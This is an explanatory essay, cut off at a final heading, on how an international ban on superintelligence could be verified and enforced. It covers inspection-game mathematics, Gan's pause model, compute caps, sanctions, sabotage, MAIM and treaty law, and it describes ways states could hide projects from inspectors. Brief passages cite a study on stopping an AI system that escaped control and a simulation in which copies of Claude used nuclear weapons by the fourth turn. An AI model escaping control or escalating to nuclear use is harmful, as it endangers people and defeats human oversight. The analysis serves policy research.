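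Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, as Daley argues, but whether it does depends on where the data go. If electricity records leave the country, whoever holds them will learn more from them every year as analysis improves. If the records stay in a sealed facility like Cankaya's, better analysis can improve detection while leaking much less information. The host must then trust the facility, and the inspectorate must trust that the records are genuine.

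Daley would also have experts from both sides attack the proposed systems and publish how uncertain the results are, while keeping the methods secret. This would make it harder for opponents to exaggerate a weakness. A group of scientists spent two decades on similar joint work before states adopted its ideas in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Daley accepts that AI moves too fast to allow that much time. Daley has in mind a looser agreement than a ban, in which the United States and China would continue to develop AI but declare their large training runs to reduce the risk of surprise. A country with a big lead might refuse even that, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

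### What Anthropic let METR publish

A recent inspection of an American company shows how the trade-off works when the two sides are on good terms. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff interviewed researchers and saw confidential data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

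Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe what was missing, though some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could hand others a "roadmap".

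This is close to the neutral inspectorate described above, since METR saw the secrets and the public received the conclusions. METR could still criticize the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

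A report with evidence removed, like METR's, would be much less convincing between rival states. Much of the evidence removed from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. An American reader may be willing to do that, but Chinese officials who received a similar report on an American laboratory would want to see the evidence themselves, which is what the company would be trying to prevent. An inspectorate that holds such evidence also becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would presumably try much harder to get into an international inspectorate.

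### Would a large enough danger make states accept the leakage?

Anthropic withheld the evidence because its competitors are still racing. Supporters of a ban can reply that states that feared extinction would care much less about losing commercial or even military secrets, because nobody gains much from a rival's training methods if using them would kill everyone.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives this reply some support. In the earlier example, an agreement failed because the two states could get 60 and 45 by breaking it, a total of 105, when peace was worth only 100. If both believed that a renewed race would probably destroy them, those figures might fall to 10 and 5. Inspections could then reveal a great deal of information before either state preferred to break the agreement.

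West Germany once accepted leakage from nuclear inspections in return for safety. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe found that the same officials also thought inspection would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. Those inspections exposed secrets about one fairly isolated industry, though, and a country that opened its AI data centres would expose far more.

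The argument that governments would not want each other's AI secrets works only if both believe advanced AI could cause human extinction, and President Trump has dismissed that danger. If one government fears extinction and the other expects to win the AI race, the second will still want the first's secrets, and the first will have reason to protect them.

Some leaks would still be harmful even if both sides feared advanced AI. Stolen algorithms would be less useful, because neither side would want to use them, but a state planning to sabotage a suspected secret project would still want the locations of data centres, their power cables and their cooling systems. The more it feared the project, the more it would want them. Inspectors need the same information to look for hidden rooms.

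## How likely and how early detection must be

Inspectors with limited access will miss some violations. A ban can still work if governments expect that a secret project would leave them worse off. How good the inspectors must be depends on what a government could gain from the project, how severe the punishment would be, and how long other countries would have to react.

According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious mathematical work on this problem in the early 1960s. An inspection game is a model in which one side checks whether the other is keeping a rule it might gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of the model in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

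### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and escapes punishment, and loses P if others punish it. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. Call the probability that inspectors detect the violation d, and the probability that punishment follows detection q. The state then loses P with probability d × q and gains G otherwise, so cheating offers no advantage when

d × q ≥ G / (G + P)

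Avenhaus derives the same condition for the simplest arms-control case, in which punishment always follows detection. A similar calculation shows how often Munich's transport authority needs to check tickets. If a fare were €3 and the fine €60, checking one passenger in 20 would be enough to make fare-dodging pointless.

The table shows how much inspectors would have to detect in two invented cases.

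| How often punishment follows detection | G = 10, P = 90 | G = 50, P = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 50% |
| Half the time | 20% | 100% |
| A quarter of the time | 40% | Impossible |

When G is 10 and P is 90, the state has little to gain and a lot to lose, so a one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough to deter it, and inspections don't have to be thorough. When both are 50, inspectors have to be good at detecting violations, and punishment has to be reliable. If others punished fewer than half of the violations they detected, even perfect inspectors could not deter the state.

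A secret attempt to build superintelligence looks more like the second case, or worse. Leaders who expect a decisive lead expect an enormous gain, and they may also believe nobody could punish them once they had the lead.

Negotiators could compensate with a heavier penalty. With G at 50, raising P from 50 to 450 would reduce the required detection rate from 50% to 10%. But governments hesitate to carry out severe threats. If they always imposed a penalty of 50 but imposed one of 450 only one time in five, inspectors would have to detect half of all violations in either case.

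Heavy penalties also require inspectors who seldom accuse the innocent, because a heavier penalty does more harm to an honest state when there is a false alarm. Suppose an honest state has a 10% chance of suffering the full penalty because of a false alarm. Complying is then worth less, so if punishment always follows detection, the required probability of detection rises from 10% to 19% when G is 10, and from 50% to 55% when G is 50.

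The inspectors' own incentives can also undermine inspections. If a state always complied, inspections would produce only costs and false alarms. The inspectorate would be tempted to stop, and the state could then cheat. Avenhaus proposes that the inspectorate announce its inspection plan beforehand, in a way that it cannot easily take back.

Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, describes a related dispute about crime. The economist Gary Becker argued that heavy penalties with little detection deter most efficiently. The political scientist George Tsebelis replied that if inspectors also respond to incentives, heavier penalties make them inspect less, while the number of offences stays the same. Later work, including Spengler's own, found that this holds only under certain conditions. Tsebelis's argument is still a good reason to specify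 the amount of inspection in a treaty, because governments that had threatened devastating retaliation might otherwise feel safe cutting the inspectors' budget.

### Catching a cheat in time

The argument so far has not depended on when detection happens, but inspectors fail if they discover a secret project only after it has succeeded. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard nuclear safeguards agreement aims to deter states "by the risk of early detection", and the agency estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives a range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these times are somewhat cautious because they leave out transporting the material and assembling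 the bomb.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, included a deadline for detection in an inspection game and called it the critical time. The equivalent for an AI ban is the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point when others can no longer counter it.

Suppose inspectors make six visits a year at times the host cannot predict, and each visit would reveal any violation in progress. They would have a 50% chance of catching a violation within a month, but only about a 23% chance within two weeks. To keep the same chance in half the time, they would have to visit twice as often.

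Surprise also lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. In one of Avenhaus's models, inspectors make one visit during the year and a thorough check at the end, and a cheat's gain grows until they discover the violation. Without inspection errors, the penalty must equal at least 50% of the gain from a full year of cheating if the host can see when the visit takes place, but only 37% if it cannot. This favours checks that the host cannot anticipate, such as Cankaya's random sampling of old records.

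A fixed quota of visits has the opposite weakness, because the host can count the visits and cheat safely after the last one. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied a state that breaks the rules several times, with a different reward for each success. For example, it might steal nuclear material in small amounts, with the last theft the most valuable because it completes a bomb. A state that trained a forbidden model in many short sessions would be in a similar position. Von Stengel found that the inspectors' best schedule is random and does not depend on how many violations they have already missed, so they can follow it without knowing that number. If they publicly commit to this schedule, the state complies for as long as any visits remain. The result assumes a penalty proportional to the reward at each step, which a treaty might not achieve.

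Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an older nuclear safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in every case the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon. Nuclear inspectors have often had years to recover from such failures, but an AI inspectorate that missed as much might have less time.

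### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long that time might be. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have agreed to pause advanced AI for 36 months, roughly as in Plan A. One country leads and the other is six months behind. Each can keep the agreement or secretly advance. The payoffs to either country are as follows:

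| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout is worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2.

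Gan then adds monitoring, measured by the average number of findings a month that it would produce against a secret project. At an intensity of m, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

If cheating is detected in time, the other country restarts its own program and both countries race, each with a payoff of 1.0. This requires that the other country prefer restarting to waiting, which Gan treats as a separate condition. If cheating is detected late or never, the cheating country keeps its payoff of 3.2.

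Two limits on m determine whether the agreement can hold. One is that monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating. A side that cheats gains 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the other side responds in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). With those figures as G and P, the formula from the simple game gives a minimum detection probability of 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. With a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce about 0.032 findings a month, which is roughly a 3% chance each month of discovering the project. The average wait for a finding at that rate would be 31 months, much longer than the window, but cheating would no longer be better than complying.

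Monitoring must also be acceptable to both countries. Mutual restraint gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, the monthly rate of findings, so m can be at most about 0.056.

Monitoring at that intensity can reach the necessary 32% only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. With a shorter window, the countries would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

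### Why growing compute shortens the window

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is twice its six-month lag because 81% of its progress initially comes from picking up the leader's advances, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. Gan treats these 12 months as the response window.

The window then shrinks, even if nobody cheats. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts two years into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but with 16 times the compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the project's own research would run four times as fast.

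| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Because racing has a payoff of 1.0, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, according to Gan. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even on the first day.

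Cooperation would also end sooner if the leader responded slowly. If the leader needed one month to restart after a finding, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needed two months, the limit would fall to month 10.9. Faster growth in compute, with a doubling every three months, would also end cooperation at month 10.9.

The countries could gain some time by agreeing to do the same safety research during the pause and verifying that as well. In Gan's example this makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable, and extends the limit to month 25.5.

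### Rivals that are nearly equal

The window is 12 months because the follower depends heavily on the leader's advances and can do little research alone. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries could never reach an agreement, though they could at half that cost.

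If the countries were equally advanced, a secret project would be ahead at once, and whether an agreement could hold would depend on how big a lead the project needed. In Gan's example, no agreement could hold if a six-month lead were decisive, but one could hold until month 12.4 if it took twelve months.

Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up in six months. The example requires at least 6.89 months, so on that estimate an agreement between the United States and China would fail from the start unless monitoring became cheaper.

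A country that expects to do badly in a race is also harder to deter, because it has less to lose if the race resumes. Gan first assumes that each country would get half the control. If the leader would instead get 60%, the follower is more tempted to cheat, and the deadline for detection moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. The monitoring works only if it deters every attempt, because 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed.

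A government might attempt a breakout anyway, because its leaders may overestimate how well they can hide a project, value control of the future much more than Gan assumes, or be desperate. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some government tries, whatever its odds of success. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds would be about 18% if 68% of attempts succeeded, but only 1.5% if 5% did.

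Reducing the success rate of attempts to 5% within a 12-month window would take about 0.25 findings a month, or a 22% chance of discovery each month. Both countries would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate about half of the attempts would succeed. To meet the 5% standard, monitoring would have to become about four and a half times cheaper. After two years the window would shrink to 5.7 months, and the same standard would require about 0.52 findings a month.

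Deterrence may be enough for many arms treaties, since a few hidden missiles would seldom decide a war between countries that already had thousands. A ban on superintelligence needs something closer to prevention if its supporters are right that a single successful violation could kill everyone.

More monitoring might not be enough to achieve that. Gan's formula treats every month as a new chance to find the project, but inspectors may have no method that can find some projects. If one secret project in five were that well hidden, at least 20% would escape detection however much the countries spent, so a 32% chance of detection would still be possible but a 95% chance would not.

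Finding a secret project doesn't stop it. In Gan's example, the other country responds by restarting its own program. This restores its share of power but raises the risk of catastrophe from 20%, when one country advances, to 40%, when both do. The threat to restart may deter a breakout, but if deterrence fails, preventing catastrophe would take a response that halts the secret project.

### How far to trust the numbers

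Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast. No evidence supports the values placed on survival and control, and Gan chose the monitoring cost and the risks in the payoff table for illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The relationships between the quantities are more reliable than the dates. A shorter window requires more monitoring under almost any plausible payoffs, but changing the monitoring cost alone can change the result from an agreement that never starts to one that ends in month 31.8.

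It is also unclear whether catching up would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would restart after 36 months and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example to attack or coerce the leader. Under a ban with no planned end, the leader would have no scheduled restart that let it regain the lead.

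Every finding in the model is true and public, but real inspectors would have to interpret odd power readings and defectors' claims. Suppose 1% of states are cheating in a given year, and inspectors detect 32% of them but also wrongly accuse 2% of honest states. Only about one accusation in seven would be correct, and governments that knew this would hesitate to punish anyone.

Gan's monitoring cost also covers only money and other resources, not the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn. If that harm were as large as the direct cost, monitoring would in effect cost twice as much, and Gan's agreement could not begin.

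Even if monitoring is affordable and good enough to deter cheating, the countries in the model may not cooperate. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so they would also need some reason to trust each other at the start.

### Capping compute or removing chips

Gan assumes that countries keep adding chips throughout the pause, but a ban could stop that. In the model, if the compute available to a secret project stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. The baseline agreement would begin with a window of at least 12 months, well above the 6.89 months it needs, and would not expire as long as nothing else changed.

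If the window was too short to begin with, a cap would not make it long enough. To lengthen it, the countries would have to take existing chips out of use. The table applies Gan's equations to a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing more from the leader. The rows after the first illustrate what would happen if the secret project could use only some of the compute that the leader had been using for research.

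| Compute available to the secret project | Window at the start, compute growing | After 24 months, compute growing | At any time, compute capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the leader had | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 25% | 8.0 months | 2.4 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 11.4 months | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| 1% | 24 months | 9.5 months | 51 months |

With a cap alone, the near-equal rival in the top row would still catch up too quickly for an agreement at Gan's baseline cost. If it also had only a quarter of the compute, its window would be long enough and would stay that way. Removing chips without capping growth would help for a while, but in most rows the window would fall below 6.89 months within two years. A project confined to 1% of the compute would need more than four years under a cap. Inspectors would have about an 80% chance of finding it in time at 0.032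 findings a month, and about a 94% chance at the affordable limit of 0.056. The remaining 6% chance of missing it is close to the 5% standard for prevention.

These gains depend on where the chips go. If a government keeps sealed chips on its own territory, it can expel the inspectors and switch the chips on. Everyone would notice at once, but the window would be the short one in the top row. Destroying the chips or moving them to another country would remove that option, though a state that feared its rivals would be reluctant to agree to either.

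Better algorithms could also shrink the window. If secret researchers kept up the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI draft assumes, a cap on chips would slow the shrinking only slightly, because the compute growth Gan assumes is not much faster, at fourfold a year. Capping compute therefore works much better if the ban on research also holds, but inspectors would find that ban harder to verify.

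## What retaliation could mean, and the argument that it would secure inspection

Good detection methods are useless if inspectors cannot get in. A government with secrets to protect might turn them away, but it might reconsider if refusing cost enough. The argument that threats could secure inspection has five premises:

1. Refusing or blocking inspectors is visible and counts as a breach.
2. The other side can impose a serious cost.
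3. That cost exceeds what secrecy is worth.
4. The other side would actually impose it.
5. A state that complies avoids it.

If all five are true, a government that weighs the consequences will admit inspectors even if it distrusts them. Critics dispute nearly all of them. Whether the threatening government would retaliate depends heavily on what its leaders fear, and whether compliance brings safety is partly a historical question. How visible a refusal would be and how severe the penalty would be depend more on the treaty's wording and on what sanctions or sabotage can achieve.

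### Would everyone recognise a refusal?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council had called for a challenge inspection. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the state still had not let inspectors in by the deadline, everyone would know, without anyone first having to find a secret project. A refusal is therefore a much clearer trigger for retaliation than progress in AI, which outsiders find hard to measure.

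A cautious government would obstruct the inspectors less openly. The draft requires the inspected state's approval of the team, so that state could object to one inspector after another. It could also shield half a building and call it managed access. Its rivals would struggle to justify sanctions over any one of these acts.

The United States or China might not need to refuse an inspection, since either could apparently veto it in the draft's council. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by letting a simple majority of its council approve a challenge inspection. That council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

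Honest states sometimes refuse inspections too. Suppose that 1% of states are cheating, and that nine in ten cheats would refuse an inspection but only one in ten honest states would. Only about 8% of refusals would then come from cheats. A treaty therefore has to punish refusal whatever the reason. Even then, the threat works only at sites that somebody suspects, so a state with a well-hidden data centre could accept every inspection request and still keep that site secret.

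### Five kinds of retaliation

Some responses punish the cheat and others interrupt the project. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Response | Does it punish or stop? | Speed | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own development | Takes away the cheat's lead, but does not stop the project | Months | A full race, with more risk of catastrophe |
| Sanctions and chip embargoes | Punish, and limit the project's growth | Weeks to years | Counter-sanctions, a crisis over Taiwan's chip factories |
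| Sabotage | Delays the project | Hours to months, once prepared | Counter-sabotage, or confusion with the start of a war |
| Conventional attack on a data centre | Stops work at that site | Hours | War between nuclear powers |
| Nuclear threats | Threaten punishment out of all proportion | Immediate | Nuclear war |

In Gan's model, a government responds by resuming development, which leaves the secret project running and adds a second one. A government that joined the ban because it feared extinction would be threatening to do what it believes could cause extinction.

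Sanctions are easier to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The United States and China trade so much that each could probably do the other serious economic harm, as the argument assumes. But sanctions would be slow to stop a project, because an embargo keeps a cheating country from buying more chips but does nothing about those it has already hidden.

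Sabotage ranges from secretly spoiling a training run to openly disabling equipment. Cutting off a data centre's electricity may not shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped control, cites two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. A foreign government would face the same difficulty and would also have no legal authority over the site.

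A missile strike could immediately stop work at a known data centre, but a project spread across 50 sites would survive. The strike would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

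Nuclear threats could also protect a country that breaks the ban. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American project, even one that broke the ban.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state racing towards superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it is finished, and expect governments that foresee this not to attempt one.

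Under the plan's escalation ladder, states would begin by spying, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, without verification and the threat of force, each side would continue in secret.

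The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which retaliation follows an attack and the attacker cannot prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the victim's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attack. Suppose that I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the victim, victory has to be worth about 12. If it has only a 10% chance, victory has to be worth 910. Submarines that survive a first strike keep that chance low, so each side can afford to wait.

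A state that lost a race to superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with, so it would have to act before its rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A government that has to act early will usually have poorer evidence.

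### The critics and the reply

AI improves gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic supports the second objection, because there was no obvious moment at which a rival should have attacked.

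Rivals may also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. It is just as possible for a government to miss real progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models. If each government knows the other might attack on bad information, each has a reason to attack first.

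Nobody knows how long sabotage would delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers can also restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. In crisis simulations that MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but only slowed them down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that real sabotage would also only delay projects, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

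A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide and fortify its projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would do this and threaten massive retaliation against any attack. They do not think it is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground takes three to five times as long and could bring the total cost of the world's largest supercomputer to several hundred billion dollars. But under a ban, a secret project might have only 10,000 chips, which a government could bury far more easily.

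In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be as precise as the critics demand. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They add that most projections give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They argue that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also attribute much of the danger to the race itself, because governments would be tempted to attack each other's projects with or without MAIM.

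The last point is persuasive, but the comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everybody notices a blackout, while a training run may look like ordinary business. A ban would help by setting the limit much earlier in development. MIRI recommends basing deterrence on chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities. A ban would also make a large training run a recognised offence. Most governments now regard such a run as normal and an attack on a data centre as outrageous.

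### Would the cost outweigh the value of secrecy?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, who object that a state that halts its AI programme ends up essentially as badly off as one that loses its programme to sabotage. A government that continues its programme and has it sabotaged would therefore be roughly where it would have been if it had complied, apart from the money it wasted.

Suppose that a successful secret project is worth 50 and a failed one loses 10. By the inspection-game formula, rivals would have to find and stop at least 83% of such projects to make cheating unprofitable. If they also imposed sanctions that reduced the cheater's payoff by 90, stopping 33% would be enough. The threat needs a punishment beyond the loss of the project. MIRI accepts that broader punishment would deter more strongly, but warns that attacks on targets unrelated to AI are far more likely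 to get out of control.

A moderate penalty for refusing inspection could persuade honest governments to admit inspectors but fail to persuade cheats, who have more to lose from an inspection. In another invented example, the penalty for refusing is 50. Inspectors would learn secrets worth 30 to an honest government, so it would rather admit them than refuse. A cheat also risks discovery. If the penalty for discovery is 100 and inspectors would find the project 80% of the time, admitting them carries an average penalty of 80, so the cheat would rather refuse.

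To persuade a cheating government to admit inspectors, other states would have to punish a refusal almost as harshly as a proven violation. They might hesitate to do this, because they would sometimes be punishing an honest government that was only protecting military secrets.

Timing also limits the threat. Sanctions that take a year to hurt will not deter leaders who expect a decisive lead in six months. The premise that retaliation can outweigh secrecy is therefore plausible for a government protecting its companies' trade secrets, but much less plausible for a government that believes it is close to a successful breakout.

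### How to make a threat firm

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how a government can convince others that it will carry out a threat it would later prefer to abandon. His work suggests three methods.

A government can publicly commit to retaliating, so that backing down would damage its reputation. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI agreement will lose more from punishment than they could gain by breaking it. Such a commitment is easy to announce, but a public threat also makes it embarrassing for the other side to give in. A promise to punish a superintelligence project also may not be credible if the project's owner could soon be too powerful to punish.

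A government can also make its response automatic. Schelling's best-known example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was too small to defend the city. But a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war after that. The MIRI draft's automatic response is much milder. The host must switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and the draft also allows for equipment that would let the council disable them remotely. This requires no decision to start a war, and the prospect of losing the use of the chips gives the host a reason to cooperate. However, it affects only chips that inspectors have already found.

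Automatic military responses would be far more dangerous than automatic shutdowns. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A temporary shutdown caused by a mistaken power reading would do little harm, but a power reading should not automatically trigger a missile launch.

Schelling's remaining method is to create a danger that neither side fully controls. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recounts Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can believably threaten to burn them both, but each can pressure the other to back down by making an accident more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". For example, a government might put its forces on alert after a rival refuses an inspection, or begin limited sabotage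 without knowing how the rival would respond.

Such threats can be believable because disaster can happen without leaders choosing it. But the danger adds up with each confrontation, and a ban that lasted for decades could easily produce ten. If each had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40%.

A believable threat does not always calm a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises between AI models. In a game between two copies of Claude, which had a record of carrying out its threats, they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. AI models in a game are poor evidence of how governments would behave, but the result fits an older criticism of deterrence theory, that confidence in one's own threats can encourage aggression.

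### From a complaint to the use of force

Under the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser can then go to the council, which can investigate and approve an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force.

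Force is supposed to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians where practical, publish the conditions under which they will stop, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate for a measured attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would, however, let a single member decide to attack, and the council would judge only afterwards whether the attack was justified.

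This procedure fits the five-premise argument badly. A member may use force when it has credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence that break the rules on training, chips or research. Blocking a challenge inspection is not one of these grounds, though barring inspectors from a declared data centre might break the rules on monitoring chips. On a strict reading, a state that kept inspectors out of a suspected secret site would face sanctions, but not force, until somebody found better evidence. This protects honest states from attack over a disputed visit, but it also weakens the threat meant to secure inspection.

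States outside the agreement would face the same threat of force. Scher and colleagues aim export controls on chips and chip-making equipment mainly at these states. The treaty text goes further and allows only members to own or operate large clusters of AI chips. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, was never this strict. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and built them too.

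International law is a serious obstacle to such attacks. The UN Charter prohibits both the use and the threat of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. The treaty text invokes Article 51 and claims that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action, though its writers admit they are not well versed in international law. When Israel made a similar claim after bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

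The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Members of a ban could promise not to treat certain attacks as aggression, but the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and the promise would not bind a state that had never joined. Neither resuming development nor most sanctions would violate the Charter. The legality of sabotage is less clear, because lawyers disagree about how much damage a cyberattack must do before it counts as force. Force and sabotage are therefore harder to justify legally than sanctions or resumed development, though they are more likely to stop a project.

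### Do inspection and sabotage support each other?

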